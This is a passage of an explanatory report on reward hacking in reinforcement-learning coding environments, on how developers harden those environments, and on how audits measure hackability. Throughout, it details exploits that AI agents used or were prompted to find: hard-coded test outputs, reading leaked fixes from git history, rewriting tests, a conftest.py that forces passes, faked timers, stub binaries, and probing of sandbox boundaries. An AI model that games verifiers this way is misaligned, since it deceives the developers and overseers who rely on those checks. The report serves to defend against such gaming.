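# Hardening reinforcement-learning environments as an answer to reward hacking

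## What is reward hacking, and what did researchers ask for in 2021?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward. Companies that build language models rely on this method for coding and other computer work, largely because a program can score the attempts without a human reading each one. Reward hacking means earning the reward without accomplishing the intended task. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers must prevent it by designing training tasks carefully enough that models do not settle on high-scoring solutions nobody intended.

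AI companies mostly respond to reward hacking by repairing the tasks. In 2021, four researchers asked more broadly for objectives that hold up when a capable system optimises hard against them. Following one small task from start to finish makes it easier to judge how far the repairs meet that request.

### One coding task, from ticket to update

Django is an open-source framework for building websites in Python. In *HttpResponse doesn't handle memoryview objects*, a user, Hunwicks, reported that Django mishandled `memoryview` objects, the Python wrappers around raw bytes that some databases use to return stored binary data. When Hunwicks put one into a web server's reply, the reply contained the text `<memory at 0x7fcc47ab2648>` instead of `My Content`. The maintainers closed the ticket with a commit, Django's *Fixed #30294 -- Allowed HttpResponse to accept memoryview content*, which changed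 one line of working code so that it converts `memoryview` values as well as `bytes` values. The commit also added a test that uses a single value. It builds a reply from a memoryview object containing the word `memoryview` and checks that the reply reads `memoryview`.

Pairs like this one are the raw material of coding environments. As Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the recipe, builders collect issues and their fixes from public repositories, restore each repository to its state before the fix, and keep the tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. Hunwicks's ticket went through this process: Ecosyste.ms' *SWE-bench Instance* lists it as task `django__django-11133` of SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark. (A benchmark measures models and does not train them, but Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for the research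 group Epoch AI, describe training tasks of much the same build.)

An environment consists of an instruction, a workspace, tools, and a verifier, the program that scores an attempt and so decides the reward. Here the instruction is the text of the ticket, the workspace is a copy of Django from just before the fix, and the tools let the model edit files and run commands. The model being trained is called the policy, because training treats it as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. In one attempt, called a rollout, the policy reads the ticket, looks through the code, changes something and stops. The verifier then runs its tests on the resulting repository. These tests are usually hidden, so the policy can't read or edit them. In this example, the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

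Because a single rollout provides little information, algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) have the policy attempt the same task many times and compare the results. If two of eight attempts pass, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failing one is 0.25 below it. The update changes the model's weights to make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, none differs from the average, so the policy learns nothing from the task.

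Now suppose that one of the two passing attempts contains the maintainers' fix, while the other makes Django return the constant string `memoryview`. A language model produced the second patch when Rajan (2026) had it attack this task for *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. The patch is useless to Hunwicks, whose page would presumably read `memoryview` instead of `My Content`. But it passes, so both attempts get the same 0.75 and the update doesn't distinguish between them.

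The prompt for Rajan's attacker included the tests, the beginning of the correct fix, and a request for patches that pass without solving the issue. A policy facing properly hidden tests would first have to find or guess the string. But similar patches also appear without such a prompt. Rajan also examined attempts used to train an open coding agent, each kept because its tests passed, and found a patch that special-cases the exact path its test checks.

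A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. An exploit is a specific way to earn full reward from a verifier without doing the task. Rajan checks for exploits in code repairs by running the repaired programs. A patch counts as an exploit if it passes the tests but the program behaves differently than it would with the gold patch, which is the known correct fix. This criterion is strict, since some differences, such as in formatting, do no harm. An environment is hackable if somebody has found at least one exploit in it.

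Hardening means changing an environment so that exploits fail and honest solutions still pass. For the Django task, adding a second hidden test with the content `My Content` would be enough. The patch with the fixed string would then score 0, the group average would drop to 0.125, and only the honest fix would score above the average, by 0.875. The second condition matters as much as the first, because a test that rejects everything also stops cheating. Rajan therefore counts a new test as a repair only if the gold patch passes it and the exploit fails it.

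A policy that somehow learned both strings could return whichever one fits, so test writers take further precautions. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, the verifier also grades altered versions of public tests, whose expected outputs the agent has never seen, and it rebuilds the program from source so that a doctored binary doesn't help. "Environment hardening" is now an ordinary heading in training reports. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 305 fixes under that heading, made across 114 environment repositories during one training run, in addition to the audits its developers did beforehand. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked robustness to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

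### What the 2021 paper asks for

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, sorted the open problems of the field under four heads: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the safety of the wider systems in which people use AI. Reward hacking comes up in section 4.3, in the part on alignment, as "proxy gaming". (Hendrycks, in the talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, treats the two terms as names for one problem.)

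The section opens with the claim that proxies are brittle and gives some examples. A governor of Delhi supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Students protect their grade averages by taking easier courses. An agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. These are all examples of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Django patch would also fit in this list.

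Hendrycks and his coauthors then propose two lines of work. One is to make the proxies themselves robust. They imagine a neural network that has learned to estimate how good an outcome is, and a second AI system trained to maximise that estimate. The second system can raise its score by finding outcomes that the network overrates. They compare this to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has crafted to make a network fail, often through changes too small for a person to notice. They therefore say that researchers should ensure that learned reward functions withstand such attacks, "and regularly test them for exploitable loopholes".

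The other line of work is monitoring. Anomaly detectors could flag deceptive or unexpected behaviour and help operators decide when to stop an agent, and other tools could check statements that humans have no time to verify. Hendrycks later wrote in notes for a research newsletter that adversarial robustness is needed to deal with proxy gaming and anomaly detection to notice it.

Hardening fits the 2021 programme, which explicitly included testing rewards for loopholes. Searching a verifier for exploits is a form of that testing. However, current practice differs from the 2021 request in two ways, and these have different implications.

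The 2021 scenario has a learned reward model, a neural network that predicts human judgement, whereas coding agents now mostly face test programs, which are probably easier to harden. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that machine-learning systems "cannot become error-free with short code patches" and that the causes of their errors are hard to locate. A test suite, by contrast, is ordinary code, and one more test closes the hole in the Django task. But neural judges are still in use. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes training experiments in which a language model did part of the scoring. The agent learned to fill its outputs with strings that looked like increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge into passing them. This is almost exactly the 2021 scenario, and the researchers stopped the exploit by adding a check on style.

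The other gap is between testing for loopholes and ensuring robustness. Testing finds only the loopholes that testers are able to find. In a 2022 follow-up post, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside hoped to make gaming a proxy difficult enough that the optimiser would be pushed into pursuing the real objective. They wrote that a value function with full adversarial robustness "should be safe to optimize". They wanted defences against novel attacks from adversaries with large budgets, with as few assumptions as possible about who the adversary is. Even a long record of closed loopholes falls short of that. The 2021 paper uses the Internet as an example of late patching. The Internet's designers did not have security in mind, and after decades of patches its protections are still incomplete and increasingly complicated.

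### Three tests for a repair

The three questions below for judging hardened environments are an interpretation of the 2021 paper, because neither text contains a checklist. The first question closely follows the wording of section 4.3, and the other two draw on the neighbouring sections.

1. Does a repaired proxy hold against an optimiser stronger than the one that exposed its flaws?
2. Does the method reach goals that no program can check?
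3. Does the trained model behave as intended where cheating would still pay?

Robustness to stronger optimisers matters because they are certain to arrive. The policy improves during training, and the next model starts from a higher level. In Rajan's audit, Claude Sonnet 4 successfully exploited 11 of 49 benchmark tasks (22.4%). With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, using the same prompt on the same tasks, the figure was 57.8%, averaged over three runs. A finding that an environment is hackable or clean is therefore always relative to a named attacker. A repair that stops only the attacker who prompted it still has some value, since current training updates no longer reward that exploit, but it falls short of what Hendrycks and colleagues meant by robustness to optimisers.

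The question about uncheckable goals comes from section 4.1 of the paper, which argues that happiness, good judgement and human autonomy are hard to define and measure, while systems optimise whatever is measurable. The same problem arises in coding tasks. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a task's unit tests while some make better engineering trade-offs than others. Hardening the tests doesn't solve this, because rewarding the better solutions requires judgement. The grader then has to be a human or a neural network, which brings back the original worry that an optimiser can fool the judge.

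The last question concerns the model rather than the proxy. In section 4.2, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the objective a system pursues in operation may differ from the one its designers specified. Elsewhere they warn that advanced agents might become deceptive without malice, because deception helps win human approval, and they cite Volkswagen, which built cars to evade emissions monitoring. A policy trained only in well-sealed environments may have learned to do the work, or it may have learned to do whatever earns reward, which in those environments was only the work. Its behavior would look the same in either case until it encountered an environment with a flaw it could exploit.

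Based on Section 4.3 alone, it would be fair to object that this asks too much of a repair to a reward, since the section is about proxies and nobody who fixes a test suite thereby promises an honest model. But the paper concludes that safety needs progress on all of its problems together, and AI companies themselves connect the state of their environments with how their models behave. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that environments which are open to cheating, or which no one can solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

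Measuring that conduct is awkward because an evaluator has to give agents opportunities to cheat and see which ones take them. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Hendrycks, plant such opportunities in difficult assignments and count how often agents try to use them. Overall rates for nine current agents ranged from about 11% to 78%. They add that a low score is evidence only that an agent passed up the planted opportunities, not that it does not cheat.

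## How do coding agents earn reward without doing the task, and what closes each route?

In a well-built coding environment, the agent sends the grader only its solution and receives nothing about the answer or the tests. In most exploits, the agent finds the answer in its workspace, changes the grader, or rigs a tool that the grader relies on. Engineers can close these routes by isolating the agent so that it can't read the answer or change the grader and its tools. Isolation does not help when the tests pass a wrong solution, as they did with the Django patch that returned a fixed string.

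### Leaked solutions

Builders take tasks from public repositories, so the fix already exists and is hard to keep out of the workspace. Git, the system that stores these repositories, records each saved state as a commit. Resetting a repository to the state before a fix only moves a pointer. As Gui explains, the later commits stay in git's database until a cleanup command removes them, and by default that command keeps recent commits and any still listed in git's log of past pointer positions. In a carelessly prepared copy of Django, an agent could list the later commits and read the maintainers' one-line change.

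Some widely used training sets left solutions where the agent could find them. *Avalon-M1* reports that SWE-Gym exposed the fix through git history and that another environment had reference solutions on a leftover branch inside the sandbox. Cutting off the internet doesn't help, because the agent can read these solutions locally. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes offline tests on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks, whose public images still contained later commits. All four Qwen models in the comparison scored higher when the prompt included explicit instructions about git.

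To keep agents from reading the git history, the training system in *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collapses it into a single commit while the agent works and restores it before grading. Before this defence was added, agents read the history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases. In another 1.9%, they downloaded the reference fix. The system now prevents this with a firewall that runs in a separate process the agent can't reach.

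A newer release of the same package also contains the fix, and it may be among the installed libraries, in a download cache or in a leftover build. Builders therefore clean caches and install as little as possible. They also have to decide which network connections to allow, since the agent's language model usually runs on a remote server. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) allow connections only to that server. They adopted an offline rule after a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of the 351 remained solved. In a later run, a Gemini model disguised a package request as traffic to the permitted server, and the network rule refused it.

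Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured the combined effect of sealing the history and restricting internet access. Its auditors judged that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs. With both restrictions in place, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Retrieval accounted for roughly 55 points of the original Opus score, but the score dropped by only 14, so the model could apparently have solved most of the tasks whose fixes it looked up.

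### Tampering with the verifier

The crudest form of tampering is editing the tests. Du and colleagues found this in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases before they began withholding the tests until grading and reverting any changes to the test files.

A more inventive exploit is to fake the running time. In KernelBench, agents write code for graphics processors, and the verifier rewards code that is correct and fast. It calculates the speedup by dividing a reference program's running time by the submission's. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, point out that the verifier reads the time from an ordinary Python function, which any code running in the same process can replace. A submission can swap in a function that always returns zero, which makes its measured running time zero and leads the verifier to report an infinite speedup for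 unoptimised code.

Checking that the timer is genuine isn't enough, because the speedup is a ratio and a submission can also inflate it by slowing the reference program. In the same work, an attacking model's submission searched the computer's memory for the reference program and loaded it with pointless multiplications before each timed run, for a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Running the reference, the submission and the clock in separate processes stops both tricks, because the submission can no longer reach the objects it would need to change.

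Many harnesses used to run the tests in the same sandbox (a closed-off software environment, usually a container) where the agent had just been working. Dan and colleagues instead save the agent's changes as a patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the original container and run the tests there, leaving behind anything else the agent altered. This caught several agents that had forged a library they couldn't download. Their solutions passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed in the clean one.

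Even in a clean sandbox, the submitted patch can carry an attack. The Python test program PyTest automatically loads any file named `conftest.py` in the repository. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, wrote a nine-line `conftest.py` that changes every test result to a pass. SWE-bench restored known test files before grading but did not remove new files, so this one stayed in place and passed almost every task. To close the route, the verifier has to discard such files or take its results from a process that the submitted code cannot influence. Dan and colleagues use a separate audit to check for forgeries inside the patch. This gives a weaker guarantee than isolation because the auditors need to know what to look for.

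### Faked results

An agent can also leave the verifier untouched and fake what it measures. One task in Zhong and colleagues' audit, which found 16% of 1,968 terminal tasks hackable, is to set up a virtual display on a server with no screen, so that browser tests can take screenshots at three resolutions. The verifier runs `xrandr`, a standard Linux program that lists the resolutions a display supports. Models that the researchers had told to look for shortcuts passed in three ways:

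- They replaced `xrandr` with a short script that prints the three expected resolutions.
- They built empty packages with the names of the required display driver and tools, which the system then listed as installed.
- They started a dummy process whose name looked like that of a running display server, and wrote files that made the startup script appear to have succeeded.

The original SWE-Bench Pro harness had a similar weakness. An agent that changed no source code and replaced the Python program with a script printing `PASSED` received full marks. Grading in a fresh container, which has its own copy of Python, removes that exploit. The display task is harder to repair because the agent's task is to configure the machine, so the grader can't replace it with a fresh one. The grader could use its own trusted copy of `xrandr`, but Zhong and colleagues note that fixing one of the three holes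 leaves the others open. A sturdier verifier would open a browser on the display, load a page chosen at grading time and measure the screenshots. The replaced program is a clear failure of isolation. The empty packages worked partly because the verifier checked for a name rather than a working driver, which is close to a flaw in the test itself.

### Incomplete tests

One SWE-Bench Pro task called for a new cache in Flipt, an open-source tool for switching software features on and off. Dan and colleagues found that the graded tests covered only how the cache handled errors, so a cache whose write function does nothing and whose read function always returns `false` would pass. An agent might write this by mistake or to save effort, without trying to exploit the tests. An agent can also exploit them deliberately by special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the test inputs and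 returns the expected answers.

Hidden tests make special-casing harder because the agent cannot copy the expected answers from a file. But everything about the tests has to stay hidden. The Avalon developers found that SWE-rebench V2, another training set, revealed the names of its hidden tests in its feedback. A policy could also gradually infer the contents of a fixed set of hidden tests if it trained on the same task many times.

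Freshly generated tests avoid this by drawing new inputs after the agent has submitted. Twenty independent tests catch a bad patch about 88% of the time if it gives wrong answers on 10% of the inputs the generator can produce, but only about 18% of the time if it fails on 1% of them. The method also needs a source of correct answers. For matrix multiplication, a trusted library can supply them. For most repository fixes, the obvious source is the reference solution, but then the agent must also reproduce any accidental behavior of that solution.

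In one task about scanning installed Mac applications, the instruction did not say to remove the `.app` ending from a fallback name. The reference solution removed it, so the tests expected `Sample` and rejected agents that returned `Sample.app`. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 141 tasks whose tests required something the instruction had not stated. Such tasks are bad for training as well as for measurement, because if honest attempts fail and only an agent that has seen the tests can pass, the update reinforces only looking at the tests.

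Leaks, tampering and most faked results come from faults in how the environment is built. The designers know what the agent should be unable to read or change, so an engineer can enforce those limits without knowing anything about Flipt or Django, and one firewall or clean container works for thousands of tasks. An incomplete test, by contrast, leaves part of the correct behaviour unspecified. Even if the Django task were perfectly isolated, an agent that guessed the string would still get full reward, because it would be submitting a wrong patch by legitimate means. To reject that patch, someone has to work out the correct behaviour for that task and write a test for it.

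The repair figures for SWE-Bench Pro reflect this difference. Dan and colleagues kept 228 of the 247 tasks whose main defect was in the grading setup or the container. Of the 34 tasks with insufficient tests, they repaired one by adding a single check and discarded the other 33, partly because their engineers generally did not write new tests. That policy is understandable, since writing a new test requires a new judgement about what the task demands. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, writes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that this judgement may depend on offline discussions and project conventions missing from the instruction.

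### How far simple hardening goes

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested several of these repairs together. The benchmark has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps, which an agent can do separately or in chains where later steps use earlier output. The baseline environment kept grading scripts and supporting data within the agent's reach, which Thaman considers common practice. Software rules searched the run logs for exploits, whether or not the final answer was correct.

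Solving one log task honestly took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 used two by listing the files in the task folder, finding an index meant for the grader and copying the answers from it. In a machine-learning task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, saw that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

Thaman ran 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, the newest of them from late 2025. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Hardening reduced the average from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance. So the honest solutions still passed. Thaman also applied each of the four measures alone:

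| Measure | Exploit rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Removal of files the task does not need | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Protected grader with strict checking of outputs | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

If each measure independently stopped its share of the exploits, all four together would leave about 1.3%. The measured 0.8% is somewhat better. One plausible reason is that an agent blocked from one route can take another, so a measure used alone looks less effective than it is in combination.

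The results call for some caution because the hardened version removed a folder of decoys that was in the baseline, although Thaman says the baseline contained no planted exploits. The sample was also small, so the large drop is more believable than the exact rates. Each model did ten instances of each family, or 60 scored steps, yet the published rates for single families go as low as 0.3%, which is less than one step in 60.

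Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Chain length alone would produce a steady rise, because each added step is another chance to cheat. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first one graded on data that the agent can't see. An agent can check its own work on the earlier steps, but from the fifth onwards it has to submit without knowing whether it will pass. If this is right, hidden tests block special-casing but make other shortcuts more likely. The experiment didn't isolate this cause, which would require moving the hidden step to a different position in the chain.

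All 13 models also cheated more often on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same exploits but took about twice as many tool calls to solve honestly. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The two Claude models that had not cheated on the easier versions did so 1.8% and 1.2% of the time, although increases that small could be chance.

### What agents still try in a sealed environment

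A lower exploit rate in a hardened environment shows that agents succeed at exploiting it less often, but they may still be looking for exploits. Gui measured this searching directly, using 20 difficult tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The environment had no network, later commits or spare copies of the source code, so there was nothing to find. Eight models from Chinese developers, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, attempted each task three times.

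Gui sorted the attempts by how far they strayed from normal engineering. The mildest was searching for commits made after the starting point. The next was searching git's raw storage for deleted commits, and the most serious was leaving the repository to search the whole disk or probe the sandbox's boundaries. Nearly every model made at least one of these attempts, usually after an honest effort had stalled. On a Linux task about a timing bug, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository with the fix still inside. It looked for later branches and deleted commits, tried the network, searched the disk for another copy of the kernel, and finally wrote its own plan.

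MiniMax M3.1 Flash showed at least one suspicious pattern on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 were each flagged on only one, the same build failure, where looking through installed packages is reasonable. No model tried anything on two of the simplest jobs, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label.

These are counts of tasks with suspicious commands, and some of the commands, such as listing the system's library folders, can be innocent. The agents could only read files, so they couldn't compile code or test their ideas, which may have pushed them towards searching. Gui believes the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. The pattern fits that explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it because it involved no training.

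In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on a multilingual version of SWE-bench with later commits removed. The same three models judged the logs by majority vote. Shutting off the network barely changed how often agents tried to get the solution instead of working it out (61–90% of runs with the network, 59–91% without it), but it reduced successful attempts from 44–79% of runs to 24–34%. Instructing agents to work out the solution independently reduced attempts to 9–14%.

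The Qwen Team saw a similar split during training in a partly hardened environment. Agents searched the repository's history in 21% of attempts, and those attempts passed slightly less often than average (57% against 60%). Agents retrieved solution material in only 4% of attempts, but 72% of those passed. Searching the history no longer helped agents pass, though they may also search mainly on tasks where they are already stuck, which would lower the pass rate too.

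A sandbox cannot stop a model from remembering a fix it may have seen in its original training data. Ludwig and colleagues count reproducing remembered code as an exploit, while Gui counts it as honest work because the model had the knowledge before the task began. Builders can avoid the problem by writing new tasks with no published solution. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, Ludwig and colleagues' judges found no successful exploits by two of the three models once the network was off, but they still flagged 24% of the runs by the third, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

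## How can an audit show that an environment is hackable?

To find out whether a task's tests accept wrong solutions, auditors usually instruct a language model to write solutions that pass the tests without doing the task. It is hard to tell whether such an attack worked, because a solution that passes may be correct.

### Attacking a task and checking the result

Rajan audited 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human engineers have screened. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labelled as the fix it must not write. It proposed up to three patches per task and rated its confidence in each. Rajan ran the 127 patches with high confidence ratings, and 25 of them passed, across 14 tasks. Without further checks, counting those 14 tasks as hackable gives a rate of 28.6%.

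On the Django ticket about `memoryview` objects, three patches passed. One was the patch that returns a fixed string. Another converted the bytes to text and back, which works for the word in the test but crashes on bytes that aren't valid text, such as most images. The third called `tobytes()`, a standard method that gives the same result as the maintainers' fix, so the attacker had solved the task despite its instructions.

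A program that compares the text of two patches would miss this, because `tobytes()` looks different from the maintainers' line. Rajan first strips out spacing and comments and discards any patch that is then identical to the reference. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then writes a short script, called a probe, that runs the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks the ones the issue describes. Rajan runs the probe twice on the reference, drops any input whose result varies, and then runs the probe on each remaining patch. Patches whose results all match the reference don't count as exploits. On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were the true fix, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%.

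This check matters more when the attacker isn't given the reference, since it then has no way to tell which patch to avoid. When Rajan withheld the reference from the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were the true fix. With the reference in the prompt, only 6 of 141 were. The attacker labelled one of its supposed exploits "minimal true fix". If a fix is one line long, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the fix itself. The model may also have memorised some of these fixes from its training data.

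Running two programs can show that they behave differently, but not that the difference is an error. One patch in the audit removes a trailing `dev` from version numbers. It handles the issue's example, `1.14dev`, but still crashes on `1.14rc1`, which the reference accepts. Whether this is an exploit or a narrow but honest fix is a matter of opinion. The rate falls from 22.4% to 16.3% if the audit counts only patches that a human reader considered hacks, and to 8.2% if it counts only differences on inputs that the issue describes. The 8.2% figure is probably too low, because the probe recorded no such difference for the Django patch that converts bytes to text, even though Hunwicks was trying to send binary data from a database.

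### The same tests against different attackers

Rajan gave Sonnet 5.5 the same prompt and the same 49 tasks, then repeated the attack without the reference. The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
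| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in the first and second rows, so the whole rise is due to the attacker. A hackability rate therefore describes the tests and the attacker together. Repeating the audit can also reveal more hackable tasks. The three runs in the second row found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks out of 49, but not all the same ones, and together they found 35.

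None of these figures predicts how often a policy would find an exploit during training. A policy doesn't see the reference, so the 32.0% is more relevant than the 57.8%. But even without the reference, the attacker saw the tests, which a well-built environment hides. On the other hand, the attacker had only three patches per run, whereas a policy may attempt a task many times and training reinforces whatever works. The tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rates may not hold for the rest.

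Models do unusually well on hackable tasks, but leaderboard scores are too weak as evidence to replace checking the tasks. Before Rajan removed three false positives from the 14 flagged tasks, 123 of 134 submitted models did better on those tasks than on others of the same difficulty, and the overall gap was 14.1 percentage points. However, random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty produced a gap that large 8% of the time, and removing the false positives cut the gap to 7.6 points. Most of the gap seems to arise because tasks that an attacker can pass at all are also easier for everyone else to pass.

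A failed attack doesn't prove that a grader is sound. Terminal-Bench-Science is a benchmark whose graders check scientific outputs such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. Rajan gave an attacking agent up to an hour on each task, and it passed none of the 61 it finished. Rajan then tried grader mutation, which needs no attacker. A program corrupts correct outputs in known ways, such as scaling them, adding noise or shuffling rows, and submits them to the grader. Five of 40 graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table in which every location was "not a number". Apparently, attackers looking for shortcuts through a task can overlook a field that the grader never checks.

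### Two audits of terminal tasks, or one

Terminal tasks are harder to check by execution because the result is often a configured machine or a set of files, and there may be no function for a probe to call. Zhong and colleagues therefore had a language model read each passing attempt and decide whether it was a hack. Their June 2026 audit found 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks (16%) hackable. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which received the task description and an instruction to look for shortcuts, but not the verifier's source code.

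In October, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported that 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%, were hackable. This is a second count of the attacks in the earlier paper, so the difference is not further evidence of the trend Rajan found, in which newer attackers broke more tasks. Both papers used the same three models as attackers, reported 4,848 passing attempts, of which the judge marked 3,632 as hacks, and described the same manual check.

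Part of the difference comes from the denominator. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Terminal Wrench*, the dataset of these attacks, that some of the five benchmarks share tasks, so the figure of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice. Dividing June's 323 by 1,860 instead gives 17.4%. The rest of the rise comes from 86 additional environments, all in the Terminal-Bench family, where the count went from 85 to 171. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, it went from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. Zeng and colleagues give no reason for this. Since the attacks were the same, either the rule for counting an environment as hackable changed or one of the counts is wrong. In April, Bercovich and colleagues had reached a third figure, 331, after running further attacks on 395 candidates.

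The researchers read through the first 49 environments in which the judge had reported a hack, and they agreed with it every time. This is good evidence that the judge rarely mistakes honest work for cheating, though the first 49 are not a random sample. It provides no evidence about how often the judge misses cheating, since nobody reports checking the attempts it called legitimate. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to cheat, yet the judge called 1,027 of its 2,146 passing attempts legitimate, compared with 38 of 1,533 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

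The terminal rates also aren't directly comparable with Rajan's. The terminal attackers had less information, but they worked as agents inside the environment and made over 40,000 attempts, more than 20 per task. Information alone can make a large difference. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that Zeng and colleagues had not yet hardened, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated successfully on 37.3% when it had to guess how the verifier worked and on 95.1% when it could read the code. Both rates are high partly because the researchers had chosen tasks that a weaker model could already hack, but they come from the same tasks and attacker.

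### Checking the repairs

Once an audit has found an exploit, a language model can write a new test in seconds to block it. Rajan generated such tests for the hackable tasks and first ran each one on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference solution. Adding one of these 65 tests would make the environment worse, because it would reject honest solutions along with the exploit.

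The faults were ordinary programming errors. One test imported a module incorrectly, and another expected Django's `escape()` function to decode special characters, when it encodes them. These errors are easy to catch by running the tests, but many auditing pipelines ask a second model whether a repair works, and Rajan's judge approved tests with these faults.

Across four versions of the repair process, the judge gave 92 verdicts that a test blocked its exploit. Running the code could check 61 of these verdicts, and 30 were wrong. In 14 of the wrong verdicts, the reference failed the test. In the other 16, both the reference and the exploit passed, so the test didn't block the exploit. Even when Rajan removed tests that the reference failed before the judge saw them, 16 of 42 verdicts were wrong. In the version without that filter, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were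 repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

Eight tasks are too few to give a reliable repair rate. Some of the failures came from Rajan's own software, which at one point gave the test writer the wrong exploits to block. Rajan found that problem only by running the tests. The paper's first version had relied on the judge instead and reported nine of 11 tasks repaired.

Models can repair tests despite the high defect rate, but somebody has to discard most of the tests they write, which is easy when a reference solution exists. In later work, Rajan kept only tests that execution had confirmed and obtained working ones for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

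### What gets rewarded in practice

Attacks show what a task permits. To find out what agents submit when nobody has told them to cheat, Rajan examined the training data for the open coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers fine-tuned it on 5,016 attempts that had passed their tests, so the tests determined which attempts the agent learned from, much as a reward would.

Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference by running both. More than half (530) behaved differently on some input, and 169 did so on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model, which had not seen these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 wrong. The share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models have to agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No human labelled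 any of these cases.

Some of the wrong fixes are hard to explain as honest mistakes. One patch checks for the random seeds the tests use and returns answers from a stored table. Others look like incomplete work, such as a registry that loads 400 of the 589 components it should. Training treats both kinds the same way. Rajan found lower rates of 5.4% and 2.3% in two other public training sets.

Counting only patches that are wrong, rather than all that differ from the reference, changes the result much more on DeepSWE, the benchmark of original tasks. Rajan probed 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and found that 542 (40%) differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the instruction. After three rounds of model review, only 12 (0.9%) were confirmed as wrong fixes. Another auditing system, TestJack, rejects 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts. Rajan points out that TestJack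 covered other models and used a different rule for confirming errors, but its figure is close to Rajan's before the reviews. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about which differences matter. Running the patches can't settle that, because it depends on what the task was supposed to require.

### Does a leaky test suite harm the trained model?

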